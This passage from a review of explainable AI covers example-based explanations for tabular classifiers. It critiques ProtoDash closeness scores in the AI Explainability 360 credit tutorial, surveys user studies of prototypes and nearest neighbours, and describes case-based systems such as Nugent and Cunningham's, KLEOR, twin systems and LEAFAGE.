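McSherry's remedy was to present the supporting and opposing features separately, using past cases as evidence for which were which. This improves on an unmarked row, but explaining a black-box classifier requires finding out which way each value moves the model's own output, for instance from the sign of an importance score.

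### Marking the closest columns

Another way to help the user is to mark the columns in which the instance and the prototype are most alike. The credit tutorial for AI Explainability 360, an IBM toolkit of explanation methods, does this with prototypes from an algorithm called ProtoDash. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, set out to pick a few rows and give each a weight of zero or more, so that the weighted rows resemble a target data set as closely as possible. If the target is a single applicant $x$, the algorithm looks for prototypes $z_j$ and weights $w_j$ that make this quantity small:

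$$k(x,x)-2\sum_j w_j\,k(x,z_j)+\sum_{i,j}w_i w_j\,k(z_i,z_j)$$

Here $k$ is a kernel, a function whose value is larger when two rows are more alike. The second term rewards prototypes that are similar to the applicant, and the third penalises choosing several that are similar to one another. Each weight applies to a whole prototype, so a weight of 0.78 means that one row accounts for 78% of the total. It does not show which of that row's columns matter, because the kernel has already merged all the columns into one number.

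The tutorial uses 10,459 applications for home equity credit, each with 23 columns from a credit report, and a small neural network that is right on 72% of the test applicants. ProtoDash searches among the training applicants whom the network put in the same class as the person in question, and returns five. The tutorial then adds a score for every column of every prototype, as a way to highlight the important features that made the rows similar:

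$$c_j=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x_j-z_j|}{s_j}\right)$$

The numerator is the gap between the applicant and the prototype in column $j$, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of that column among the five prototypes. Identical values score 1, and the score falls towards zero as the gap widens.

The formula does not include the model. The network affects which applicants are eligible as prototypes, but the scores would be the same for any other classifier that led to the same five rows. For $x$ and $p$ in the loan example, age and years in the job, which neither model uses, would score 1.00 under both model A and model B, while income and debt would score lower.

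In the tutorial, for example, the network rejects applicant 1272. The table compares some of the applicant's values with those of the top prototype, another rejected applicant. The last column comes from a different method in the same tutorial, which searches for a small set of changes that would make the network approve the application.

| | Applicant 1272 | Top prototype | Closeness | Value that leads to approval |
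|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts never paid late (%) | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | no change |
| Worst lateness ever (8 is best) | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | no change |
| Worst lateness in the last year (7 is best) | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | no change |
| Average age of accounts (months) | 52 | 53 | 0.99 | 66 |
| Credit inquiries in six months | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | no change |
| Satisfactory accounts | 17 | 19 | 0.78 | 21 |
| External risk estimate (higher is better) | 65 | 73 | 0.73 | 81 |

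According to the tutorial, the closeness scores show a loan officer that the applicant resembles a group of rejected applicants in delinquency (late-payment) behaviour and therefore poses a similar risk. But the behaviour they share is a spotless payment record, and the data set's dictionary lists higher values in all three lateness columns as signs of lower risk. This published example has the problem McSherry described, because the officer counts the applicant's best qualities as grounds for rejection.

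The changes in the last column are better evidence about which features the network uses. Together they create an invented row that differs from the applicant's in three columns and is approved instead of rejected, so the network must use at least one of those columns. They don't show that the network ignores late payment, because the search could only raise values and the three lateness columns already had their best ones. The search also couldn't test whether a lower credit card balance would have helped.

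The closeness score for the same two values can also change sharply depending on the other prototypes. Comparing five credit inquiries in six months with none gives a score of 0.83, because another prototype has 66 inquiries and raises the standard deviation to about 26. Without that prototype, which has only 6% of the total weight, the standard deviation would fall to 0.5 and the same comparison would score less than 0.001.

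The tutorial's other example, applicant 8, repeats the case of models A and B with real data. The network approves this applicant, who has no instalment debt. The top prototype has none either, so its closeness on that feature is 1.00. The loan officer in the tutorial infers that the applicant belongs to a group of approved people with practically no debt. But an earlier part of the tutorial trains a much simpler model on the same data, a rule that uses only two columns. It rejects applicants with at most 17 satisfactory accounts if their external risk estimate is 75 or lower, and applicants with more accounts if their estimate is 72 or lower. The rule is right on 70% of its test applicants, nearly as many as the network. Applicant 8 has a risk estimate of 82 and 22 satisfactory accounts, and the prototype has 85 and 23, so the rule approves both. A bank that used the rule could show applicant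 8 the same prototype, and the officer could draw the same conclusion about debt, although the rule doesn't use debt.

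## What people learned from example cases

A patient user could work out that model A uses the debt ratio by comparing applicants $x$, $p$ and $q$. Experiments are needed to show whether people really reason this way. Researchers have run several with tabular data, but few included a question about which columns the model had used. In some, participants predicted the model's output or made decisions with its help, and in others they only gave opinions of the explanation. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on another. People can like an explanation that has taught them nothing, and they can predict a model's output from general knowledge if the two happen to match.

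### Predicting the model's output

The best result for prototypes comes from Tan and colleagues, who recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They trained a tree ensemble to classify a car as fuel efficient if it travels more than 19 miles per gallon on the highway. One group studied a set of prototypes, and the other studied plots of Shapley values with guidance on how to read them. Each person then predicted the model's output for 13 cars. Two of the 13 were checks on ability and attention, one of which required participants to answer "fuel efficient" whatever they believed. The researchers kept only the 42 people who passed both checks.

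This experiment measured understanding of the model, because the correct answer was the model's output, not the car's real mileage. People who had seen prototypes were right 79% of the time, compared with 72% for those who had seen Shapley plots ($p=0.035$). Both groups were about equally confident, at 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale. This result is evidence against the claims that prototypes always fail on tabular data and that lay readers would always be better off with importance scores.

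The result is modest, though. The gap between the groups is less than one car per person. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only an advantage of prototypes, and a two-sided test would have given a $p$ of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. There was also no group without an explanation, so we don't know how much either group learned. The cars come from a data set in ggplot2, a plotting package for the programming language R, and 156 of the 234 cars in that data set do more than 19 miles per gallon. If the model's outputs for the sampled cars followed the same proportions, somebody who always answered "fuel efficient" would have been right about 67% of the time. Somebody who knew that large pickups use more fuel than small cars would have done even better.

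One participant in the prototype group did infer a rule, writing that the model seems to think that "vehicles with smaller engines will automatically be more ...", and answered accordingly. The word "automatically" suggests that the participant was describing the model's behavior and not just their own beliefs about cars. But the participant also mentioned being familiar with cars, and the rule is true of real cars, so the experiment can't show whether people learned such rules from the prototypes or already knew them.

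Participants apparently saw at most eight columns for each car, including engine size, number of cylinders, type of transmission and class of car. The data set has 11 columns, but one is the highway mileage that determined the label, and the make and model seem to have been hidden, since the participant who noticed the engines wished to know them. A person can read eight familiar columns for several prototypes and remember the main pattern, but the credit applications in the AI Explainability 360 tutorial have 23 columns, many of them technical, and hospital records can have far more.

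Besides the table's width, the correlations between car features are a reason to doubt that the result carries over. Cars with large engines usually have more cylinders and belong to heavier classes, so a participant who wrongly thought that the model relied on cylinders would still have predicted most of its outputs correctly. In the loan example, someone who confuses income with debt as the feature the model relies on makes wrong predictions for applicants with a low income and little debt. A wide table may have many columns that vary independently, in which case a mistake about which one matters leads to more wrong predictions.

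Participants also had a different task from a refused applicant, who already has the model's output and wants the reason for it. Participants used the prototypes as a global explanation, forming a general idea of which cars the model classifies as efficient and applying it to new cars. Tan and colleagues leave open how the number of prototypes affects people's predictions. They expect smaller sets to be easier to use, but a surrogate built from more prototypes generally predicts the true classes more accurately.

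### Naming the factor behind a decision

A more direct test is to ask people what decided a particular output. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluating XAI*, using a program that advised on insulin doses. The participants were healthy people who imagined having type 1 diabetes. One group received rules, for example that the program advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees and would advise a normal dose above 30. A second group received two past situations as similar as possible to the present one, one in which the program's advice had proved correct and one in which a different dose had been right. A control group received no explanation.

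The second group's explanation should be a favourable case for examples because it includes a close example from the other side of the decision boundary. According to the count in the yes/no example, a row of the opposite class that differs in only a few columns rules out all the other columns. Yet the people who saw rules were better at identifying the factor that had decided the advice. The overall effect on understanding was small, and neither kind of explanation taught people to predict the advice in new situations.

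People were less able to identify a factor from a pair of examples than from a rule that named it. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected this, because a rule states the decision boundary, while readers have to infer it from examples. Their second experiment examined how people used the advice. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow it even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. The researchers suggest that both kinds give details of a single decision without the underlying rationale.

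Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, also tested understanding. In one experiment, 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 predicted whether an area's main tree was spruce or fir. Each person judged 32 cases, first without help and then again after seeing the model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw one of four explanations: the nearest neighbours, a counterfactual, or one of two kinds of feature score. At the end, all participants answered questions that tested their understanding of the model and separately rated how well they thought they understood it.

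How well the explanations worked depended heavily on the task. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a 2022 finding about people with some knowledge of the subject. Feature contributions, a kind of importance score, did more than the other explanations to help them understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain and trust it to the right degree.

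That seems to contradict the car study, in which prototypes beat feature scores, but the two studies showed participants different things. Tan and colleagues presented a representative set of rows and asked about the model's general behaviour, whereas Wang and Yin showed people the neighbours of each case as they judged it. Wang and Yin's design is closer to a nearest-prototype explanation, and their samples were much larger. Together, the studies suggest that examples convey what a class looks like better than they explain a single decision.

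### Making decisions with the model's help

Many experiments measure whether people make better decisions about the world. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud as they worked. Half judged whether somebody earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, based on nine columns such as age, occupation and hours worked. The other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Both groups had help from a random forest.

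Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then saw them again with the forest's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a bar chart of importance scores from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the forest's outputs near the case. For the other eight, it was the two nearest neighbours in the training data, each with the forest's prediction and the true answer. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the forest got wrong, so it was right on only 62.5% of them. On the income task, people were right 61.1% of the time alone, 60.6% with importance scores and 71.1% with examples, which was also better than the forest alone.

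The improvement over working alone was not quite significant ($p=0.07$) and was based on 104 income decisions that 13 people made with examples. Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat their numbers as exploratory. Still, their breakdown of the decisions shows where the improvement came from. The forest was wrong in 39 of the 104 decisions. The table sorts these by whether the forest had also been wrong about the two neighbours.

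| Forest's predictions for the neighbours | Person decided correctly | Person decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 11 | 2 |
| Wrong on one | 1 | 8 |
| Right on both | 3 | 14 |

When people saw that the forest had misclassified both neighbours, they nearly always overruled it. In the other cases, they caught only 4 of its 26 errors. In this sample, whenever the forest misclassified both neighbours, it also misclassified the instance, so people could spot these errors without knowing which columns it relied on.

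A typical nearest-prototype explanation gives no such warning, because it often leaves out the true class. Even if it included the true class, the model would probably be right about a row that is typical of its class. The income result is therefore a good argument for showing people the model's record on similar cases, but weak evidence that they can infer the model's reasons from a row.

The think-aloud recordings support this. When participants judged whether a neighbour was similar, they gave more weight to the columns they thought ought to matter. One accepted a neighbour because the two people had similar education and working hours. Another rejected one because, at that age, the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree could be important. Both relied on sensible ideas about incomes rather than inferences about the forest. They couldn't have learned much about the forest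 from the neighbours anyway, because the program picked them by Euclidean distance on the raw columns, without using the model.

When Chen and colleagues asked participants how to improve the explanations, some wanted the program to highlight the features on which the instance and the examples agreed or differed. Others wanted to see the impact of the differences, or to change a value themselves and check whether the prediction changed. Across both tasks, 11 people preferred importance scores, 10 preferred examples and 5 had no preference. These preferences were a poor guide to performance, since seven of the 11 who preferred scores had made better decisions with examples.

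Wang and Yin did not find that examples led to better decisions than feature scores, and Chen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Wang and Yin's experiment showed only neighbours that the model had classified correctly, one from each predicted class, so participants never saw a pair of errors that would have warned them. If this explanation is right, the benefit of examples depends more on whether they include the model's mistakes than on how closely they resemble the instance.

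In a larger and more recent online experiment by Cau and Spano, 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan requests. They worked without AI, with a prediction alone, or with a prediction explained by examples, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. Counterfactuals, which show how a request would have to change to get a different decision, improved overall accuracy. They also reduced mental effort when the AI was right, even though participants found them less understandable. Feature scores did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of help. The main outcomes were accuracy, reliance on the AI and mental effort, so the experiment can't show whether people who saw examples knew which loan attributes the model had used.

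The success of counterfactuals fits the loan example, where the useful comparison for applicant $x$ was a row that differed in one column and got a different decision. But people may also have followed the AI more readily when they saw a counterfactual. In this study they relied on the AI more when it was right, which raises accuracy, though the same willingness would be harmful with a model that is often wrong.

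### Opinions of the explanation

Ratings are the easiest outcome to collect, and the most detailed comparison of ways to display a case relies on them entirely. Gates and colleagues used the drink-driving problem, with 85 real cases. Each case had five features: gender, frame size, amount drunk, meal eaten and time spent drinking. A program based each prediction on the most similar past case. The 89 participants, 90% of whom had a background in science or engineering, each looked at 12 predictions. They saw every one of four displays three times:

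- the nearest case alone
- the nearest case with a table of similarities and differences
- the nearest case with the same information in sentences
- the nearest case over the limit and the nearest case under it.

After each prediction, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave good information about the system's decision-making, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future. Gates and colleagues had expected all three richer displays to be rated higher than the nearest case alone. Ratings for the two similarity displays did not differ significantly from those for the nearest case alone, and the display with a counterexample was rated lower. On average, people rated the counterexample display between 0.3 and 0.4 of a point below the similarity table.

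Marking similarities may still be useful in other settings. The program in this experiment gave all five features equal weight, so a participant who assumed that every column counted equally would have been right, and no display could have shown that some columns mattered more than others. The program also based its prediction on the nearest case, whereas a prototype only stands in for whatever a forest or neural network computed. With five everyday features, people can find the differences without help.

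Gates and colleagues recognise this limit but still expect explanations of similarity to be useful in complex domains. They cite a two-participant experiment on designing medicinal tablets, in which participants preferred a visual display of similarities to text.

The low ratings for counterexamples are also hard to interpret. A close case from the other class is often the most informative one to show. It also makes the prediction look less certain, which is uncomfortable but may be correct. About half of the 12 predictions were wrong, and participants weren't told which, so a display that lowered their trust in the program might have been useful. Their ratings did vary with whether the prediction was correct, but without a record of their own judgements we can't tell whether the counterexamples helped anyone catch an error.

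Gates and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Doyle and colleagues tested case-based explanations on three problems, including whether to admit children with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, to hospital. Adding the nearest case with the opposite outcome made little difference overall, but people found it useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong.

Gates and colleagues also describe a 2003 experiment by Cunningham and colleagues on the drink-driving problem, in which participants found predictions much more convincing when explained with a case than with a rule. In the insulin experiment, however, rules were better for identifying the deciding factor. An explanation can evidently be more convincing yet less informative, so high ratings for example cases are not evidence that people know which features the model used.

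### Choosing and marking parts of an example

Marking the important features is an obvious thing to try when an example alone doesn't identify them, and some participants in the income study asked for this. The available experiments of this kind used images. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) drew a box around the part of a picture that most influenced a neural network, and another around the matching part of a similar training picture. They showed 163 people 24 pictures that the network had misclassified, half with boxes and half without, mixed with eight it had classified correctly. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the network's label was correct.

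Boxes made a difference only for some pictures. In one of the two sets, people found four of the 12 wrong labels fairly plausible, and the average rating for these rose from 2.83 without boxes to 3.04 with them. One of these ambiguous pictures showed a pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". The box showed that the lemon was the part of the picture the network had used, which made the label seem more reasonable. The effect was small, and the researchers picked out the ambiguous pictures only after seeing the ratings. The one-sided test gave $p=0.036$, so a two-sided test would again not reach the usual significance threshold.

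Kenny and colleagues interpret the change as better calibration, since the pie did contain lemons. They also acknowledge the worry that highlighting can make wrong answers look less wrong. Similarly, a loan officer who sees from a marked column that the model relied on debt might think a refusal is well-founded, whether or not the applicant's debt was a good reason for it. The participants didn't have to say what the network had used, so the ratings are only indirect evidence that they understood it.

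Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, used feature importance differently. They drew no boxes and let importance decide which examples to show. The pictures were handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants were not expected to know. For each digit, the program finds the regions that matter most to the network and builds an average image $P_c$ by taking the median of every pixel over the training images of class $c$. It then scores each training image $N$ of the predicted class by

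$$L(N)=\rho\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert M^i\odot(N-P_c)\rVert^2$$

Each mask $M^i$ is 1 inside an important region and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it removes the differences outside that region. The constant $\rho$ was 1 in the experiment, and there were up to seven masks per digit. Participants saw the three images with the lowest scores. The formula compares each candidate with the average of its class and doesn't use the image being explained, so the method favours typical members of the predicted class over close matches to that image. This makes it more like choosing prototypes than neighbours.

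Ninety-eight people judged 36 classifications, half of them wrong, with either these typical examples or ordinary nearest neighbours. Those with the typical examples correctly judged whether the network was right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the others, and took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. They were more sceptical of the network's errors, rating them 2.49 out of 5 for correctness compared with 2.83, and rated its correct answers about the same. Here too, people performed better without finding the explanations more helpful or trusting the system more.

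The improvement probably occurred because a nearest neighbour can make an error hard to see. When a network mistakes one digit for another, the closest training image of the wrong class may be an unusual example that resembles the instance, whereas a typical example makes the mismatch obvious. This advantage of prototypes over neighbours might extend to tables if users can recognise when a row doesn't fit its class. But people can see at a glance that a digit is missing a stroke, while a loan applicant may differ from a typical refused applicant in 15 of 23 columns, and whether that suggests an error depends on which of those columns the model uses.

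Neither image experiment can show how well marking would work on a table. Marking might help more on tables than on pictures, because a marked column gives users information that the values don't contain, while a box around a lemon adds little if the viewer has already noticed the lemon. It might also help less, because viewers can often see why a marked piece of a picture is relevant, but can't see this from a marked number. Karolczak and Stefanowski's alike parts mark columns in this way, but no one has tested them with users.

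The two loan models would be suitable for testing whether marking the important features helps people. One group would see applicant $x$ and prototype $p$, with the debt ratio marked for model A and the income marked for model B, and would then predict what each model does if $x$ pays off some debt or earns more. A second group would see the same rows without marks and could only guess which model they were dealing with, so any advantage for the first group would have to come from the marks.

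## Using feature importance to choose the case: the Dublin systems

Before a program can mark the debt ratio for model A, it has to determine that model A uses it. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, described a program that measures how a black box responds to each feature, uses the measurements to pick a past case, and writes a short text about the features for the user. They worked at Trinity College Dublin on case-based reasoning, where programs often justified an answer by showing the most similar past case. They already recognized a weakness in this practice: a similarity measure can contain a good deal of expert knowledge, and a novice without that knowledge may not see why the case is relevant.

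### Querying the black box around the instance

The program starts by making artificial cases. Each is a copy of the instance that differs in one feature, because the program has added some noise to a number or swapped one category for another. The black box then supplies its output for every copy. With enough of these outputs for each feature, the program fits a linear model that counts the copies closest to the instance most heavily. If $f$ is the black box, $a_k$ an artificial case and $K$ a weight that grows as $a_k$ gets closer to the instance $x$, the program looks for the coefficients $b$ that minimise

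$$\sum_k K(x,a_k)\Bigl[f(a_k)-b_0-\sum_j b_j a_{kj}\Bigr]^2$$

The size of $b_j$ measures how sensitive the output is to feature $j$ near the instance, and its sign gives the direction. The program then searches the original training data for the nearest case, weighting each feature by the size of its coefficient. A simple distance of this kind is

$$d(x,z)=\sum_j |b_j|\,|x_j-z_j|$$

A feature with a coefficient of zero has no effect on the search. This form of the distance also doesn't depend on the features' units. Changing the unit of income from thousands of euros to euros makes the gap between two applicants 1,000 times larger and the coefficient 1,000 times smaller, so their product stays the same.

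Nugent and Cunningham fitted the model locally because a feature's effect can vary from case to case. They tested their approach on a neural network that predicts a person's blood alcohol level from weight, gender, last meal, units drunk and time spent drinking. After somebody stops drinking, the level rises while the body absorbs the alcohol and then falls. A straight line fitted to the whole curve might be almost flat, making time seem unimportant, whereas a line fitted near one point follows the slope there.

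The paper gives three sample explanations, all for men who had eaten lunch:

| | A: instance | A: case | B: instance | B: case | C: instance | C: case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 79 | 70 | 85 | 80 | 73 | 69 |
| Minutes drinking | 200 | 270 | 60 | 60 | 210 | 200 |
| Units drunk | 9.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood alcohol | 26 | 21 | 12 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The text under each pair first lists the important features in order and then describes the differences that matter. In A, it explains that the retrieved man drank less over a longer time, and that both differences lower his alcohol level. In C, it lists only the amount as important, which is right because body weight can't affect the alcohol level of someone who has drunk nothing. A single set of feature weights for all cases would not have shown this.

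The other two texts are less impressive. They list all five features as important, so the user learns only their order. The program treats a difference of 5 kg as significant in B but ignores 9 kg in A, where the men had drunk twice as much and weight should have had a larger effect. Nugent and Cunningham don't report how closely the local models fitted the network, so the cause of this inconsistency could be the network or a poor fit. The text in B also attributes the gap between 12 and 14 to weight, but 12 is the network's prediction and 14 comes from the data, so part of the gap could be the network's error.

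The evaluation consists only of these three samples, and no users took part. Nugent and Cunningham judged the samples convincing and in line with an intuitive understanding of the problem, but agreement with intuition doesn't show that the texts describe the network correctly.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter. The earlier model refuses anyone who has high debt or a previous default. If an applicant has both, lowering the debt alone or removing the default alone doesn't change the refusal. Both features therefore get a coefficient of zero, although together they are the entire reason for it. SHAP would give each of them one half if the reference applicant had neither.

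### Cases nearer the decision boundary

Even with good weights, the nearest case may not be the most persuasive one. In *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004), Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argued that a case between the instance and the decision boundary supports a prediction better than the nearest neighbour does. If a program predicts that you are over the limit for driving, the prediction is more convincing when the program shows you somebody of your sex and weight who ate the same meal, drank less and was still over. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument, because a conclusion that holds for the weaker case should hold even more strongly for yours.

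Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, set out the formula for explanation-oriented retrieval. A case $z$ from another class has no value as an explanation, and a case from the predicted class has the value

$$U(z,x)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,u_j(z_j,x_j)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $u_j$ is a curve that a domain expert draws. If the prediction is "over the limit", the curve for alcohol is high for people who drank somewhat less than the instance and low for people who drank more. It also falls off for people who drank far less, because they are no longer comparable. In a test on nine problems, an expert preferred the case that this formula selected in eight. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the instance.

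The expert has to draw a curve for every feature and every class, which makes ten curves for the five drink-driving features. Cummins and Bridge avoided this work with a program that finds the closest case on the other side of the boundary. The simplest version then shows the case of the predicted class that is most similar to that closest case. They tried this on data from 127 people in Dublin pubs one evening in February 2005. Thirty staff and students compared pairs of explanations for correct predictions and chose the more convincing one. The simplest version beat the expert's curves by 27 votes to 2, with one person undecided.

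Those votes measure persuasion, which is what Cummins and Bridge wanted. They distinguish transparency, an account of how a system found its answer, from justification, support that convinces the user that the answer is correct, and they aimed for justification. A refused applicant who asks which features the bank's model used wants transparency. The expert's curves can't provide it, because they describe how alcohol or debt affects people in general, and a black-box model may use those features differently.

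### The effect of each difference

An *a fortiori* argument only works on users who know whether each difference between the instance and the retrieved case makes the predicted outcome more or less likely. In the 2009 journal version of *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham repeat the warning that users may not see why a retrieved case is relevant. They examine explanation-oriented retrieval and a second approach, the knowledge-light explanation framework, which fits a logistic regression around the instance and uses it to describe the effects of these differences. The framework is "knowledge-light" because an expert does not have to write out how the features cause the outcome.

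A logistic regression predicts a probability $P$ by way of the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, which are positive when $P$ is above one half. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so each difference between two rows adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose the local model around loan applicant $x$ is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{1-P(\text{refuse})}=10\times\text{debt ratio}-0.5\times\text{years in job}-2$$

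This is model C's score minus its threshold of 2. The bank could show any of three refused applicants, $p$, $s$ or $t$:

| | Debt ratio | Years in job | Effect of debt difference | Effect of job difference | Log-odds | P(refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.55 | 6 | | | 0.5 | 62% |
| $s$ | 0.52 | 6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| $t$ | 0.52 | 4 | −0.3 | +1.0 | 1.2 | 77% |
| $p$ | 0.90 | 6 | +3.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 98% |

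Applicant $s$ is the best case to cite. The bank refused $s$ despite a lower debt ratio than $x$ has, and nothing else differs, which strengthens the case for refusing $x$. The prototype $p$ is a poor choice because its debt ratio is so much higher that $x could reasonably object to the comparison. Applicant $t$ is also a poor choice, because two fewer years in the job more than cancel the advantage of lower debt, although $t$ looks as good as $s$ to somebody who reads only the debt column. A user who doesn't know how the model weighs the two columns can't work this out from the rows, but can see it from the effects in the table.

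Describing these effects in text also addresses McSherry's worry that a shared or differing value may count against the prediction. Doyle's thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, argues that even a suitable case is often not enough by itself, and adds text explaining why the case is suitable and noting any aspects that are not. Doyle built such a system to advise on children with bronchiolitis. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham (2006) reported that the explanations made the system more useful to medical practitioners. The practitioners received cases and text together, so the result doesn't show how much each helped.

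Admitting uncertainty can also make an explanation less popular. *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) reports a preliminary user study in which caveats appeared to damage confidence in the system, even though the program added them when it was uncertain. The low ratings for counterexamples in the 2023 drink-driving study are consistent with this.

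A more recent paper, *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* by Peters, Bex and Prakken, returns to the problem of differences that cancel out. Their program argues for and against a prediction by citing differences between cases, and they model which differences can compensate for others. Experts define these trade-offs with help from a rule-based classifier. In the loan example, an expert might say that a long time in the job makes up for some debt. That could justify the bank's decision, but the bank's model may not make that trade-off.

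### Twin systems

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) included Nugent and Cunningham's way of weighting features in a comparison. A twin system pairs a neural network with a program that retrieves nearest neighbours from the same data. The network makes the prediction, and the retriever uses feature weights from the network to find cases that explain it. If the network has learned that location matters more than floor space to house prices, the retriever should favour houses in similar locations.

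Kenny and Keane compared seven ways to get the weights. Three are global, giving each feature one weight for the whole data set. "Sensitivity" sets a feature to zero and records how much the output changes. "Perturbation" raises and lowers the feature, here by 20%. "Connection weights" follows the network's internal weights from each input to the output. The four local methods are Nugent and Cunningham's linear model and three versions of Kenny and Keane's own method, COLE.

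COLE replaces each row with a list of contributions, which are the amounts each feature added to or subtracted from the network's output for that row. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value times its weight. Under model C, applicant $x$ becomes 5.5 for debt and −3 for years in the job, and $p$ becomes 9 and −3. Age contributes zero for everybody, so it doesn't affect which rows are close. A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, so COLE estimates the contributions with methods that trace the output back through the network. DeepLIFT worked best of these methods. The retriever then looks for the rows with the most similar contributions.

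Kenny and Keane scored the methods by training small networks on seven tabular data sets and using each retriever to predict the classes of the test rows. Their measure, agreement, is the same as fidelity. They removed the training rows that the network had misclassified, but keeping those rows did not change the ranking of the methods. The connection-weights method ran on only the four data sets with two classes, so the last column averages those four for every method.

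| Weighting method | Fidelity, seven data sets | Fidelity, four two-class data sets |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Nugent and Cunningham's local model | 0.933 | 0.960 |
| Sensitivity | 0.944 | 0.952 |
| Perturbation | 0.949 | 0.966 |
| Connection weights | | 0.954 |
| COLE with DeepLIFT | 0.990 | 0.983 |

Over all seven data sets combined, Nugent and Cunningham's method did worse than the three global methods, but on the four two-class sets it beat two of them. Kenny and Keane ran it with the software for LIME, which works in a similar way, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to the original 2005 program.

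Part of COLE's clear lead probably comes from how it computes contributions. When there are more than two classes, it computes them towards the class that the network predicts, for both the training rows and the test row. The lists therefore contain information about the prediction that the retriever has to match. COLE with DeepLIFT scored a perfect 1.000 on all three data sets with more than two classes. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) presents this as a strength, since the neighbours have the same predicted class as the instance and similarly important features. This does help in choosing cases, but it makes fidelity a poor test of whether the weights are right.

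Fidelity can also be high when the weights hardly matter. On census data, the retriever without weights agreed with the network on 98.7% of test rows, and the seven weighted versions ranged from 98.2% to 99.1%. Such small differences are weak evidence of which method found the columns the network used. Kenny and Keane wrote that agreement does not show whether a system delivers good explanatory cases, and they left user studies for later.

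For their survey *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers on twin systems, the earliest from a South Korean group in 1999. Fewer than five of all the papers they examined had adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

### Choosing the case and telling the user why

A program can use importance scores to choose a case, and it can also show them to the user to explain the choice. If it uses them only to choose, the user doesn't see the most useful information. Suppose each bank runs Nugent and Cunningham's program on applicant $x$, with three past applicants to choose from: $p$, $q$ and a new one, $r$. Under model A, the program gives weight only to the debt ratio, provided that the artificial cases vary it enough to cross the threshold of 0.50. Under model B, the program gives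 weight only to income.

| | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Age | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 42 | 0.55 | 6 | 41 | |
| $r$ | 95 | 0.57 | 15 | 60 | model A's bank |
| $q$ | 43 | 0.44 | 6 | 41 | model B's bank |

This is progress, since the two banks now show different rows. The applicant at model A's bank might even guess the reason for the decision, because $r$ is close to $x$ only in debt. But the applicant at model B's bank sees a row that matches in age and years in the job and nearly matches in income. Income is the reason, and nothing in the row distinguishes it from the other two features. One sentence naming the important feature would tell either applicant the reason.

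The systems differ in whether they show users which features matter. *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) does so with a bar chart of feature importance, beside five similar rows from the predicted class and five from the other. To estimate importance, the program finds the closest training row with the opposite prediction, collects rows of both classes around it and fits a linear model to them.

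| System | What determines the choice of case | What the user learns about the features |
|---|---|---|
| Nugent and Cunningham | local weights from the black box | a ranked list and the effects of differences |
| Explanation-oriented retrieval | an expert's curves | nothing without added text |
| KLEOR | closeness to a case across the boundary | nothing |
| Knowledge-light framework | usefulness as an explanation | the effects of differences |
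| Twin systems for tables | weights or contributions from the network | nothing |
| LEAFAGE | local weights from the black box | a bar chart of importance |

For images, Kenny and Keane also showed which region mattered most, and Kenny and colleagues later developed this into the boxes used in the highlighting study.

Telling the user about the weights matters more when the distance follows the model closely. LEAFAGE multiplies the ordinary distance between two rows by the gap between their weighted sums. Under model C's weights, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.95 and 14 years in the job has a score of 2.5, the same as $x$. The gap is zero, so LEAFAGE would treat this applicant as a perfect match even though the two rows differ greatly in both columns. Without an explanation of the weights, the user would not know why LEAFAGE chose that row.

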